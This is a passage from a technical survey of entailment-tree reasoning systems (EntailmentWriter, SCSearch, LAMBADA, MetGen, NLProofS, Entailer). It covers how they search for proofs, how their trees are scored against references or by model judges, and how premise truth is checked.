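EntailmentWriter produced fully correct trees for 35.3% of questions in the first task, 25.6% in the second and 2.9% in the third. Dalvi and colleagues counted a tree as correct only if it closely matched the annotators' tree, so these figures leave out some valid trees with a different structure. The third score is low partly because EntailmentWriter could take only 25 retrieved facts as input, and on average the search tool found two-thirds of the ones it needed. Accuracy also fell sharply as trees got larger. In the second task, the model got 79% of one-step trees right, 18% of two-step trees, and none of the 51 trees with six or more steps.

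About half of the imperfect trees had wrong or missing leaves. One was supposed to explain why mosquitoes fly towards carbon dioxide, but it left out that mosquitoes feed on animal blood, so it could not connect animals with food. In about a fifth, the leaves were right but the model combined them badly. One of these was supposed to show that you cannot see someone in a dark room, but the model started with one person in the room and another looking in, and derived that the second could see the first.

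Dalvi and colleagues also checked 100 individual steps from imperfect trees and found that 30 were good. Of the bad steps, 47% had conclusions that did not follow, because the model used a fact from elsewhere in the input without citing it. Another 41% merely repeated a premise. Such steps are valid, so a checker who looks only at validity will pass them.

Training on artificial logic first helps a little. Morishita and colleagues trained another model on their random proofs before training it on EntailmentBank, and its share of correct trees rose from 36.8% to 39.2% in the first task and from 31.2% to 32.6% in the second. Training on RuleTaker first helped about as much, so the wider range of rules in the random proofs gave no clear advantage on EntailmentBank's looser, human-written steps.

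### What the datasets leave out

Science exams have answer keys and invented worlds have solvers, so none of these datasets shows informed people rejecting each other's premises or weighing evidence on both sides. The writing is also unusually clean. Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues rewrote the 39% of FOLIO's draft stories in which they found factual errors or bias, and removed ambiguous wording where they could. A model trained on the result gets little practice with words that change meaning partway through an argument, as "traffic" may in the airport tree.

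Long arguments are missing too. The longest proofs have 17 steps in EntailmentBank and 20 in P-FOLIO, while a policy report or a legal judgment could easily need hundreds.

EntailmentBank also lacks negative examples. All its hypotheses come from correct answers, and its annotators meant every step to hold. RuleTaker and its successors include many statements that cannot be proved, but a model trained only on EntailmentBank gets no examples of hypotheses it should decline to support. Verifiers also need bad steps in their training data to learn to reject them. In *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search*, Yang, Deng and Chen (2022) generated bad steps automatically. The training data for Entailer, a later system, included bad steps that people had labelled. Automatic generation is cheaper, but the errors it produces may be easier to spot than those a capable model makes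 when trying to reach a particular answer.

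## How does a system search for a tree?

To build a tree, a system has to choose which facts to combine and then write a conclusion for them. Yang and colleagues describe a dilemma over whether to give the model the hypothesis while it does this. A model given the hypothesis tends to invent steps that reach it, but withholding the hypothesis results in many valid steps that don't help prove it.

One of their examples comes from EntailmentWriter, the model Dalvi and colleagues trained to write whole trees. The hypothesis was that the next new moon will occur on June 30. The premises were that a new moon is a phase of the moon and that a phase recurs 28 days after it last occurred. The model concluded that the next new moon will occur "28 days after June 2". Neither premise mentions June, so the model apparently worked out the date from the hypothesis.

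Hiding the hypothesis prevents this, but then nothing directs the model toward a useful conclusion. In the airport example, it could validly combine P1 and P2 into "airports have pathways for airplanes", which has nothing to do with congestion.

### One pass

EntailmentWriter is given the hypothesis and writes the tree from start to finish. This is fast, taking about two seconds per question in Yang and colleagues' version, but the model can't go back and replace a bad step.

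The model's confidence is also a poor guide to whether the facts support a hypothesis. In *Natural Language Deduction through Search over Statement Compositions*, Bostrom, Sprague and colleagues (2022) trained a similar model and gave it some hypotheses that the facts did not support. When they compared a tree for a supported hypothesis with a tree for an unsupported one, the model was more confident in the supported one only 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

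### Forward chaining

Bostrom and colleagues' own system, SCSearch, builds trees from the facts upwards:

1. List every pair of facts and score how promising each pair looks.
2. Take the best pair and have a language model write what follows from it.
3. Have an NLI model judge whether the new sentence entails the hypothesis. If it does, stop.
4. Otherwise, pair the new sentence with every earlier one, add those pairs to the list, and go back to 2. Give up after 20 steps.

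The hypothesis affects which pair of sentences comes next and when the search stops. The model that writes the conclusions receives only that pair, so it cannot copy a date from the hypothesis.

The difficulty is the number of possibilities. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of $n$ facts, so 25 facts make 300 pairs, and each new sentence adds more. If each pair yields one conclusion, the number of different sequences of $k$ steps is

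$$\prod_{i=0}^{k-1} \binom{n+i}{2}.$$

With 25 facts, there are about 34 million possible sequences of three steps and 5 trillion of five. Many differ only in the order of their steps, but there are still far too many to try.

How a system scores pairs therefore matters a great deal. Bostrom and colleagues gave SCSearch 25 facts, a mix of necessary and irrelevant ones. When it tried pairs in the order they arose, it reached only 5% of the supported hypotheses. A trained scorer given only the pair raised this to 8%, and one also given the hypothesis raised it to 47%. Extra training for the model that writes the conclusions brought it to 53%. The true figure is probably higher, because Bostrom and colleagues set a strict stopping test that missed about a third of the sentences that entailed the hypothesis. For example, it missed that "sugar is soluble in water" entails that sugar cubes will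 dissolve in water.

Human annotators judged 82% of SCSearch's steps valid, compared with 65% for the one-pass model. Hiding the hypothesis did not remove every error. Given the statements that earthquakes can change the earth's surface and that "in a short amount of time" is similar to "rapidly" to combine, the model concluded that earthquakes change the surface rapidly, although nothing follows from the two together.

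### Backward chaining

Kazemi, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *LAMBADA*, worked in the other direction, on puzzles like RuleTaker's that come with a list of facts and a list of rules. Their system prompts a large language model to do each part of this procedure:

1. Look for a fact that proves or disproves the hypothesis.
2. If there is none, find the rules whose conclusions match it.
3. Take the shortest such rule and turn its conditions into smaller hypotheses.
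4. Apply the whole procedure to each of those, down to a fixed depth. If any of them fails, try the next rule.
5. If they all succeed, check whether the rule affirms or denies the original hypothesis, and answer "proved" or "disproved". If no rule works, answer "unknown".

To prove that Bob is green, for instance, the system finds the rule that rough people are green and tries to prove that Bob is rough. It then finds the rule that big people are rough and checks the facts, which include that Bob is big.

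Kazemi and colleagues illustrate how searching backward reduces the work, using seven facts about Anne and five rules about who is white. A forward system has to find two facts and a rule that fit together among 105 possible combinations. A backward system can go through the five rules one at a time and check the two conditions of each, which takes at most ten lookups.

Backward chaining still needs much more computation as proofs get deeper. If each hypothesis matches $b$ rules and each rule has $c$ conditions, there may be $(bc)^d$ smaller hypotheses at depth $d$. With two rules of two conditions each, that is 1,024 at depth 5. LAMBADA reduces the work by storing earlier results and abandoning any branch that returns to a hypothesis it is already trying to prove.

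On the puzzles Kazemi and colleagues tried, Selection-Inference, a forward system from Creswell's group, called the language model 3.8 times as often as LAMBADA at depth 1 and 11.8 times as often at depth 5. It also repeated inferences, and when it failed to find a proof that existed, its five inferences were all different only 29% of the time.

LAMBADA's proofs were mostly correct. When the same model wrote an ordinary chain of thought and got the right answer, its proof was correct in only 28% of the 50 cases that Kazemi and colleagues checked. The most common error was a made-up fact or rule. The proofs got substantially worse when the model was told to write its whole chain of thought backwards, from the hypothesis to the facts. LAMBADA's advantage seems to come from looking up facts and rules in separate calls, where the model has little opportunity to invent them.

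LAMBADA works only if someone supplies the rules and they fit in the prompt. Everyday knowledge doesn't come as a list of rules with matching conclusions. For a claim about runways and congestion, a model would have to break the claim into premises itself, and something else would have to check whether those premises are true, as in Entailer and the later systems NELLIE and TREEWISE.

### Working from both ends

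Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *METGEN*, combined forward and backward steps. Their system, MetGen, keeps several partial arguments at once, each with a target sentence and the facts available to prove it. It repeats the following round up to five times:

1. A scoring model rates every pair of facts as a possible forward step, and every combination of the target and one fact as a possible backward step.
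2. Other models carry out the top 10% of these steps. A forward step writes a conclusion. A backward step writes the premise that is still missing, which becomes the new target.
3. The scoring model rates the resulting partial arguments and keeps the best ten.

Suppose the target is "nuclear fusion is important to star formation", and one of the facts is that if one thing requires another, the second is important to the first. A backward step should then produce "nuclear fusion is required for star formation" as the new target.

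With 25 facts, there are 300 possible forward steps and 25 backward ones, and MetGen tries about 32 of these for each partial argument. It keeps only ten partial arguments after each round, so the total work grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds rather than exponentially. But it may discard the beginning of the right argument because it looked unpromising.

Hong and colleagues trained MetGen's step-writing models to perform particular kinds of inference, such as substitution or applying a rule. Human judges rated 70% of MetGen's steps valid, compared with 38% for a one-pass model. Part of the improvement came from a drop in steps that relied on an uncited fact, from 17% to 2%.

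The backward steps mattered less than the scoring. Removing them lowered the share of fully correct trees only from 28% to 27% in the task with distractors (irrelevant facts mixed in with the necessary ones). When Hong and colleagues replaced their trained scoring model with an off-the-shelf measure of the facts' similarity to the target, the share fell to 3.2%.

### NLProofS

Yang and colleagues' system, NLProofS, uses a prover to write proof steps and a separate verifier to check them. The prover is a T5 language model trained to write the next step, given the hypothesis, the facts and the proof so far. The verifier is a RoBERTa model that takes the premises and conclusion of a single step and gives a score from 0 to 1 for whether the conclusion follows.

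A program made the verifier's bad training examples by altering good steps. It removed a premise, replaced a premise with a similar but irrelevant fact, or replaced the conclusion with a copy of a premise. Some of the labels are wrong. For example, the step to I1 in the airport tree would be labeled invalid if P2 were removed, although it never needed P2. A step whose conclusion copies a premise is valid but useless, so the verifier's score mixes validity and usefulness.

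NLProofS stores everything it has found in a *proof graph*, which contains the facts, the intermediate conclusions, the hypothesis, and the steps that connect them. A conclusion can support several later steps, but the graph keeps only the best step found so far for reaching it. Every fact has a score of 1. If step $s$ derives conclusion $u$ from premises $v_1, \dots, v_l$, then

$$\text{score}(u) = \min\big(\text{score}(s),\ \text{score}(v_1),\ \dots,\ \text{score}(v_l)\big).$$

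A step's score is the average of the verifier's score and the prover's own score for how likely the step is. The whole proof has the same score as its weakest step. This prevents circular arguments, because a conclusion can never score higher than its premises and so can't raise their scores.

The search begins with the proof that the prover writes when it simply takes its favourite step each time. It then repeats this loop:

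1. Pick part of the graph at random to serve as a partial proof. Whenever this includes a conclusion, it also includes everything beneath it.
2. Have the prover propose several next steps, and discard any that cite premises the partial proof doesn't contain.
3. Score each remaining step.
4. Add any new conclusion to the graph. If the conclusion is already there, replace its old step only if the new one gives it a higher score, then update everything above it.
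5. Stop when a round changes nothing, and return the best proof of the hypothesis.

Here is one update with made-up numbers, loosely based on one of Yang and colleagues' examples. The hypothesis H is that planting trees prevents soil from washing away. There are three facts:

- A. Planting trees increases the number of trees in an environment.
- B. Tree roots reduce soil erosion.
- C. Soil erosion is soil washing away.

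The initial proof derives I, "planting trees reduces soil erosion", from A alone. That step leaves out the roots and scores only 0.40. The step from I and C to H scores 0.90.

In the next round, the prover proposes deriving I from A and B. The prover's score is 0.70 and the verifier's is 0.90, so the step scores 0.80. This is better than the old step and replaces it:

```
Before                                After

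H   min(0.90, 0.40, 1) = 0.40         H   min(0.90, 0.80, 1) = 0.80
|                                     |
+-- I   min(0.40, 1) = 0.40           +-- I   min(0.80, 1, 1) = 0.80
|   |                                 |   |
|   +-- A   1                         |   +-- A   1
|                                     |   +-- B   1
+-- C   1                             +-- C   1
```

The step from I to H hasn't changed, but H's score has doubled because the weakest step beneath it has improved. If the prover now proposed a step straight from A and C to H with a score of 0.50, NLProofS would ignore it. If the prover had worded I differently the second time, the new wording would have been a separate conclusion in the graph, and H's score would not have risen yet.

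### Did the verifier help?

When the supplied facts included distractors, NLProofS wrote fully correct trees for 33.3% of EntailmentBank questions, compared with 27.7% for MetGen. It found exactly the right leaf premises for 58.8%, compared with MetGen's 46.1%. When it had to find its facts in the whole collection, it wrote fully correct trees for 6.9% of questions, slightly below MetGen's 8.6%.

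Most of the improvement came from writing the proof one step at a time. Yang and colleagues' own one-pass model scored 27.1%, and the stepwise version scored 31.8% without any search. Search guided only by the prover's scores reached 31.9%, and adding the verifier's scores raised this to 33.3%. Scores varied by about 1.5 points between training runs, so the verifier's contribution is hard to distinguish from chance. Using the verifier's scores alone gave a worse result, 29.7%.

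The verifier mattered much more on RuleTaker, where many of the statements are false or can't be proved. Removing it cut the share of correct answers from 99.3% to 67.0%. Yang and colleagues explain that the prover was trained only on good steps, so it had not learned to give low scores to proofs of false statements. This weakness doesn't show up on EntailmentBank because all its hypotheses are true. When someone uses a tree to decide whether to believe a claim, the claim may be false, so the RuleTaker result is probably the better guide to how much a verifier helps.

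Some evidence also suggests that search with the verifier improved individual steps. Yang and colleagues labelled 100 steps from each of three systems by hand. They judged 43% of EntailmentWriter's steps valid, 65% of those from their stepwise prover without search, and 77% of those from the full system.

Yang and colleagues tested which part of NLProofS limited its performance by giving the prover and the verifier information they would not normally have. Adding the annotators' own steps to the prover's suggestions raised the share of correct trees by 29 points. Telling the verifier which steps were the annotators' raised it by less than one point on its own, and by a further nine once the prover had its help. A search can only choose among the steps that the prover proposes, and the prover often failed to propose the right one. Its suggestions were also repetitive, sometimes listing the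 same premises in a different order.

All this roughly doubled the running time, from 2.2 seconds per question to 4.4.

### Training with rewards

Search starts again with every question. Reinforcement learning does more of the work during training, when the model builds trees, receives a reward for good choices, and becomes more likely to make similar choices later. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress this difference in *When LLM Meets Tree Search* because researchers use the word "reward" in both methods. In search, a reward guides the work on one problem and leaves the model unchanged.

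*RLET* (2022) was an early application of reinforcement learning to entailment trees. Its model picks one step at a time until it picks "end". *SEER* (2024) also trained a model with reinforcement learning. In *Natural Logic at the Core* (2025), Shi, Ding and colleagues objected that both used fixed rewards, which could not reflect how good a step was. They proposed a graded reward based on *natural logic*, a way of judging inferences by comparing phrases directly instead of translating sentences into formulas.

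For example, every sunflower is a flower, so "Ann bought a sunflower" entails "Ann bought a flower". Negation reverses the direction: "Ann bought no flowers" entails "Ann bought no sunflowers". Shi and colleagues calculate the reward for a new conclusion as follows:

1. A language model splits the conclusion and the hypothesis into short phrases, and an algorithm matches them up.
2. A classifier labels how each pair is related, choosing from seven relations such as equivalence, entailment and negation.
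3. Another classifier detects contexts that reverse the direction of inference, and the system adjusts the relations there.
4. A simple set of rules combines the relations into a verdict of entailment or contradiction. The reward is the product of the probabilities of the individual relations.

Shi and colleagues describe this as a check on the logical consistency of each step. But it seems to compare the new conclusion with the hypothesis, and a sentence can be close to the hypothesis without following from its premises. If it does make that comparison, the reward mostly measures relevance, and the invented "June 2" might score well.

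Their model still beat every earlier system they compared it with. The table gives some of the shares of fully correct trees they report. Apart from GPT-4, all these systems use the same 770-million-parameter version of T5 to write their steps.

| System | Method | With distractors | Whole collection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EntailmentWriter (small version) | One pass | 23.2% | 1.2% |
| MetGen | Two-way search | 27.7% | 8.6% |
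| NLProofS | Forward search with a verifier | 33.3% | 6.9% |
| SEER | Fixed rewards | 34.7% | 12.9% |
| Shi and colleagues | Natural-logic rewards | 36.5% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4 | Prompting to explore several lines of thought | not given | 11.0% |

The recent gains are small. The test set has 340 questions, so the lead over SEER is about six trees with distractors and one tree with the whole collection. In the easiest task, where the model receives only the facts it needs, replacing the graded reward with a fixed one lowered the score from 42.6% to 40.6%.

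### Prompting large models

GPT-4 scored only 11% despite being a much larger model, partly because the task limits every system. Hong and colleagues found that for 68% of questions, the 25 facts their search tool retrieved lacked at least one fact in the annotators' tree, so no method of combining those facts could match the annotators on more than about a third of the questions. The scoring also favours models trained on EntailmentBank, because they have learned how its annotators tended to divide up an argument.

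The same advantage may explain part of a more recent result. Gupta (2026), in *From Sentences to Proof Trees*, tried various prompting strategies with several language models and also trained models to write proofs, partly with reinforcement learning. The best trained model beat every prompting strategy on EntailmentBank, so training is worthwhile for anyone who wants trees in this style. But the result doesn't show that the trained model reasons better.

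A stronger model could also search more, but this helps only if there is a way to recognise a good result. Wei and colleagues conclude that tree search works best where a system can check answers reliably, as in mathematics and programming. They report typical gains there of 10–40% over taking the model's first choice at each point. They class questions that depend on retrieved documents as only partly checkable, and warn that search on these questions is fragile when the scores are noisy.

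Entailment trees have the same problem, because a search for high scores will also find the verifier's mistakes. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts 5% of invalid steps, and a search proposes 20 invalid steps towards a false hypothesis. If the verifier's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. With 100 such steps, the chance is over 99%.

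## How can a tree be scored when many proofs are valid?

Researchers calculate the percentage of fully correct trees for MetGen, NLProofS and similar systems by comparing each model's tree with an annotator's. But a true claim can usually be argued for in several ways, so a tree can differ from the annotator's and still be valid. Dalvi and colleagues tried to prevent such alternatives. In their two easier tasks, they gave the model few facts to build with. In the third, where the model can use the whole collection of facts, they removed the few sentences that closely resembled the annotator's leaves. They then treated the annotator's tree as the only right answer, apart from changes in order.

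### Matching a tree to the annotator's

Leaf premises come from a fixed list, so a program can compare them by label. Intermediate conclusions are harder, because the model words them itself. Dalvi and colleagues pair them up by the leaves beneath them. If $A$ is the set of leaves under one of the model's conclusions and $B$ is the set under one of the annotator's, their overlap is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

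The program pairs each of the model's conclusions with the annotator's conclusion that gives the highest overlap, or with a blank if they have no leaves in common. It then calculates four scores:

- *Leaves*: whether the tree uses the same leaf premises.
- *Steps*: whether each step has exactly the same premises as the annotator's matching step.
- *Intermediate conclusions*: whether each one means the same as its partner. A language model called BLEURT rates the similarity of the two sentences, and a rating above 0.28 counts as a match.
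- *Overall*: 1 if all of the above are perfect, and 0 otherwise.

The first three are F1 scores. If the model's tree has $p$ items of some kind, the annotator's has $g$, and $m$ of them match, then $F_1 = 2m/(p+g)$.

Dalvi and colleagues give an example in which this goes wrong. The annotator drew the hypothesis from three premises in one step, and the model did it in two:

```
Annotator's tree          Model's tree

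H                         H
+-- S1                    +-- I
+-- S2                    |   +-- S1
+-- S3                    |   +-- S2
                          +-- S3
```

All three leaves match, so the leaf score is $2 \times 3/(3+3)$, or 100%. The annotator's only step has the premises S1, S2 and S3. The model's first step has the premises S1 and S2, and its second has I and S3. Neither matches the annotator's step, so the step score is $2 \times 0/(2+1)$, or 0%, and the overall score is 0. Yet both of the model's steps may be valid, and smaller steps are easier to check.

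Combining premises in a different order can have a similar effect. In the airport tree, a model might first combine P1 and P3 to conclude that congestion usually decreases as an area gains runways, and then use P2 to apply this to airports. The leaves under its first conclusion overlap by 1/3 with those under I1 and by 2/3 with those under I2, so the program pairs it with I2. It also pairs the model's second conclusion with I2. The annotator reached I2 by combining I1 and P3. Neither of the model's steps combines those two, so both count as wrong and the overall score is again 0.

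Dalvi and colleagues tested how much this matters by rating 50 trees from the easiest task by hand. They judged 58% fully correct, whereas the automatic score was about 35%. With only 50 trees, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 71%, and they were rating their own model's work, but the automatic score is clearly too low. It can also be too high. In a check on 300 hand-scored examples, BLEURT correctly identified 88% of the matching sentences but also counted 20% of the non-matching ones as matches.

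Researchers kept using these scores anyway, for example in *Dynamic MOdularized Reasoning for Compositional Structured Explanation Generation* (2023) and *Faithful Question Answering with Monte-Carlo Planning* (2023). The scores take little effort to calculate and make systems easy to compare.

A grader can also use a reference without requiring the proof to match it. In mathematics, *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) describes a model judge that reads a reference solution but accepts other routes. In 48 of 50 cases, the judge agreed with former Mathematical Olympiad medallists on whether a proof solved the problem.

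### Errors in the references

All of this assumes that the reference is a good argument. Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021), in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, tested this for three collections of human explanations. WorldTree supplied most of EntailmentBank's facts, QASC has two-sentence explanations of science answers, and e-SNLI has explanations of NLI labels. They rewrote each explanation as premises and a conclusion, translated these into logic, and judged whether the conclusion followed:

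| Verdict | WorldTree | QASC | e-SNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valid, with every premise needed | 12% | 18% | 31% |
| Valid, with unneeded premises | 27% | 8% | 31% |
| Invalid, but a plausible extra premise would fix it | 39% | 22% | 18% |
| Invalid because of a simple logical error | 6% | 18% | 10% |
| Invalid, with no obvious way to fix it | 16% | 35% | 10% |

On average, 58% of the explanations were invalid by a strict standard. Nearly half of these lacked only a premise that most readers would supply without noticing. For example, one argument about bean plants needed the premise that if a change in the environment affects something, then the environment affects it. About 32% of all the explanations had worse problems. One from QASC concluded that chordates are vertebrates because both have a closed circulatory system. The conclusion is also backwards, since vertebrates are a kind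 of chordate.

Valentino and colleagues also found that 27% of the WorldTree questions and 49% of the QASC questions had more than one plausible answer and an explanation that gave no reason to prefer the official answer. The airport tree also gives no reason to prefer its official answer over other plausible ones.

These figures are rough. The two annotators agreed only 72% of the time, and the percentages fit samples of about 50 explanations each, although the samples were supposed to contain 100. EntailmentBank's trees are probably better than WorldTree's explanations, because its annotators added missing facts and wrote out the intermediate conclusions.

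P-FOLIO's proofs should be a safer reference, since each step cites its premises, but only 202 of the 386 that Ansari and Liza audited passed. A language model, o3-mini, translated each step's conclusion into first-order logic, and a solver then checked whether it followed from the cited premises. Of the 1,305 steps that the solver could test, 230 did not follow from the premises they cited. Ansari and Liza then tested those 230 against all the premises of the problem and examined the remaining failures by hand:

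| What went wrong | Steps | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The conclusion follows from the full set of premises, but not from those cited | 191 | A step concludes that some German politician sat in two parliaments, but cites only the premise about his memberships and not the one that he was a German politician. |
| The annotator reasoned badly | 21 | A song is not all three of classical, something Max listens to and from the 12th century. The annotator concludes that it isn't from the 12th century. |
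| The model mistranslated the step | 11 | The dataset's formulas treat "Wildfeed" as a category, and the model treats it as a name. |
| The dataset's own formula was wrong | 7 | The premise describes Bob as a businessman, but the formula only describes him as a business person. |

The 52% pass rate is therefore a poor measure of how well people reason. Ansari and Liza confirmed bad reasoning in only 21 of the 1,305 steps, or 1.6%. The 191 incomplete citations would still be faults in an entailment tree, where a reader is supposed to judge each step from the premises directly beneath it.

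Translating into logic also limits what the audit can show. The model could not produce a usable translation for 143 of the 1,514 steps, mostly because the problem's formulas lacked the necessary vocabulary. Ansari and Liza examined 50 steps that had passed and found that 46 translations kept the original meaning, so some steps may have passed when they should not have. Before the audit, they had also excluded 354 problems in which the dataset's formulas did not support its own answer, so the audited proofs came from the cleaner part of the dataset.

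### Scoring without a reference

Some methods avoid references by scoring the argument directly. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, proposed 18 scores of four kinds:

- *Semantic alignment* scores mostly compare each step with the most similar sentence in the source text, to find steps with no basis in it.
- *Semantic similarity* scores compare whole steps or whole arguments, for example to find repetition.
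- *Logical inference* scores use an NLI model to look for contradictions between steps, or between a step and the source.
- *Language coherence* scores measure grammar and how predictable the wording is.

None of these metrics measures whether a step follows from its premises. An unsupported step can score well if it stays on topic and contradicts nothing, as the leap from "congestion usually decreases" to "most effective" does.

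Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *ReCEval*, came closer to testing validity. Their *correctness* score uses an NLI model to estimate whether the premises stated in a step entail its conclusion, and another check looks for contradictions with anything earlier. Their *informativeness* score measures how much a step helps a language model predict the answer $a$. For step $s_i$, it is roughly

$$\log p(a \mid s_1, \dots, s_i) - \log p(a \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}).$$

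A step that repeats a premise gains little, so the score can catch valid but useless steps. But $a$ is whatever answer the model gave, so a step that leads towards a wrong answer can also score well. As in NLProofS, an argument scores only as well as its weakest step, so the score can also penalise good arguments. In 27% of the human-written arguments from EntailmentBank, at least one step failed to make the answer more predictable.

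Both teams tested their scores on arguments in which they had planted errors and on arguments that people had marked. They measured agreement using Somers' $D$, which is the share of pairs of arguments differing in quality that the score orders correctly, minus the share it orders incorrectly. Guessing gives 0, and perfect ordering gives 1.

Planted errors were often easy to find. In EntailmentBank, ReCEval's correctness score had an agreement of 0.89 with planted errors that invented information and 0.88 with added negations, but only 0.39 with swaps. Its agreement with people's ratings of overall quality was 0.36 on arithmetic problems and 0.22 on questions about a passage. Its agreement with the logical errors people had marked was lower, at 0.25 and 0.16. Ignoring ties, a value of 0.25 means the score puts about 63% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. ROSCOE's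 scores also agreed much better with planted errors than with people's judgments.

Golovneva and colleagues also found that no fixed score threshold works across datasets. A threshold that identifies repetition in EntailmentBank would reject almost every argument in another dataset, including the good ones.

### Do model judges agree with people?

A newer method gives a strong language model the argument and a set of grading instructions. Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough comparison with human grading in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*. They collected 2,598 answers from three fairly small models to questions that required combining several facts. Two people labelled each answer, and a third settled disagreements.

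In 97.3% of cases, the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with the final human verdict on whether every step had support. The reported figures imply that it missed about 7 of the 539 answers with an unsupported step and wrongly flagged about 63 of the other 2,059. But the conditions were favourable, because all the evidence was supplied, each question had one right answer, and the judge was much stronger than the models it graded.

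Chu and colleagues also scored whether the argument as a whole addressed the question and supported the answer given. One model was asked which of two films had the director born first. It correctly established that *Moonstruck*'s director was born before *Please Give*'s, then answered "Please Give". Of the 313 arguments that failed in this way or pursued the wrong question, 145 had no bad steps, so scoring a tree requires a separate check on whether its root answers the question. Three older tools that check claims against evidence caught at most 11% of those 145, at a setting that wrongly flagged no more than 5% of good arguments. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 87%.

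Model judges are less dependable on specialist subjects. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares model judges with two experts on 60 pieces of reasoning about chemistry. The judges' scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59 and 0.72, while the experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.65. Averaging the scores for each model that wrote the reasoning raised the correlations with the experts to 0.86 and 0.92. Judges may therefore be good enough to rank models but unreliable for scoring a particular argument.

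High agreement can also be misleading. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people agreed 97% of the time on whether a model had carried out a required step in a human-rights case. But nearly every answer contained the step, so they would often have agreed by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), strong models agreed fairly well with Korean lawyers about which legal issues an answer covered and resolved correctly, but weaker open models did not.

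How much of an argument a judge sees may also matter. *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (Do, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) compared judges that saw the whole solution to a mathematics problem with judges that saw only the steps so far. Hiding the later steps raised one judge's accuracy at spotting incorrect steps from 75% to 93%, while its accuracy at judging whether a step followed from the earlier ones stayed at about 90%.

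### When similar models write and grade

If the same model writes and grades an argument, it may approve a bad step for the same reason it wrote that step. Models also tend to favour their own answers, a bias that *Beyond the Surface* (2025) calls self-preference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) looks for a similar preference among models from the same family. This preference is hard to measure, since a judge may prefer a related model's answers simply because they are better.

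Training can also introduce the problem. Chu and colleagues trained models to avoid the failures they had found, using examples that GPT-5.6 Sol had written and filtered. GPT-5.6 Sol then graded the trained models, so part of the improvement could come from learning what that judge accepts. For this reason, they also had people audit the results.

Some scores have never been compared with human judgments. *TRACE* (2026) proposes a score based on Toulmin's parts of an argument. The score has a correlation of 0.74 with answer accuracy and 64% agreement with a model judge on mathematics. Neither result shows that the score can recognise a valid argument, because models often reach right answers by bad reasoning, and the judge, also a model, may have the same weaknesses.

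Using a different kind of grader may help. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), a second model audits the judge's reasoning. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) replaces the judge with a small NLI model and a program that assembles the model's verdicts into a graph. This method found about as many errors as a large language model when answers stayed close to their sources. It did badly on paraphrases, scoring 0.62 against 0.75 for a specialised fact-checking model, because it tended to treat reworded claims as unsupported. That could be a problem for entailment trees, which constantly reword their premises.

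## Are the premises true, and does the model believe them?

The root of a tree can be false even if every step holds, because a leaf premise may be false. One can test a leaf either by looking for a source outside the model that supports it or by asking the model whether the leaf is true.

A premise can pass one test and fail the other. *Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022) presents an imagined conversation in which a system argues that a magnet can attract a penny because pennies are made of copper and copper is magnetic. A model that has learned this mistake about copper will affirm it when asked, although no physics textbook supports it. In the conversation, the user corrects the mistake, and the system then argues that a magnet cannot attract a penny. Neither of them questions the premise that pennies are made of copper, although the US Mint switched to pennies made mostly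 of zinc in 1982. A model can also fail to affirm a well-sourced premise, for instance if it concerns an event after the model's training ended.

Someone deciding whether to accept a conclusion needs to check whether its premises are true. Checking whether the model believes them helps to trace a wrong answer to the mistake behind it. But a premise that the model affirms may still have played no part in producing the answer.

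### Entailer

Entailer builds trees by backward chaining, with no supplied list of facts. A single T5 model with 11 billion parameters does three jobs:

1. Given a hypothesis, it writes premises that might entail it.
2. Given any statement, it scores from 0 to 1 whether the statement is true. This is the *direct score*.
3. Given some premises and a conclusion, it scores whether the conclusion follows.

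Both scores are the probability that the model gives to the word "true" when it has to answer "true" or "false".

EntailmentBank has no bad arguments for a model to learn from, so Tafjord and colleagues used an early version of their model to generate arguments for wrong answers to the dataset's questions. One of these arguments was that a rabbit has six legs because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs. Crowdworkers then labelled the premises and steps of 3,673 such arguments.

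If a hypothesis $H$ has premises $p_1, \dots, p_n$, its *proof score* is

$$\text{proof}(H) = \text{step}(p_1, \dots, p_n \to H) \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \text{score}(p_i),$$

and its overall score is whichever is higher, the direct score or the proof score:

$$\text{score}(H) = \max\big(\text{direct}(H),\ \text{proof}(H)\big).$$

Entailer keeps a set of premises only if they raise the score of the sentence above them. Here is one of its arguments, extended by a level and with made-up numbers:

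```
A suit of armour conducts electricity.       direct 0.60, proof 0.90
|   step 0.95
|
+-- A suit of armour is made of metal.       direct 0.97, proof 0.94
|   |   step 0.99
|   |
|   +-- A suit of armour is made of steel.   direct 0.96
|   +-- Steel is a metal.                    direct 0.99
|
+-- Metals conduct electricity.              direct 0.98
```

The model gives the hypothesis a direct score of only 0.60 but gives the two premises beneath it high scores, so the proof scores $0.95 \times 0.97 \times 0.98 \approx 0.90$. This is higher than the direct score, so Entailer keeps the premises. It then tries to support "a suit of armour is made of metal" in the same way. This proof scores $0.99 \times 0.96 \times 0.99 \approx 0.94$, below the sentence's direct score of 0.97, so Entailer discards the proof and the sentence becomes a leaf. The search goes at most three levels deep. Entailer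 does this for every answer option and picks the one with the highest score.

The search therefore stops wherever the model scores a statement higher than any argument for it. Unfortunately, this means the model is least likely to break down the false statements it scores highest. If it gives "copper is magnetic" a score of 0.99, hardly any proof can score higher. Scores that high are common. In one published example, "a paperclip is made of steel" gets 0.995.

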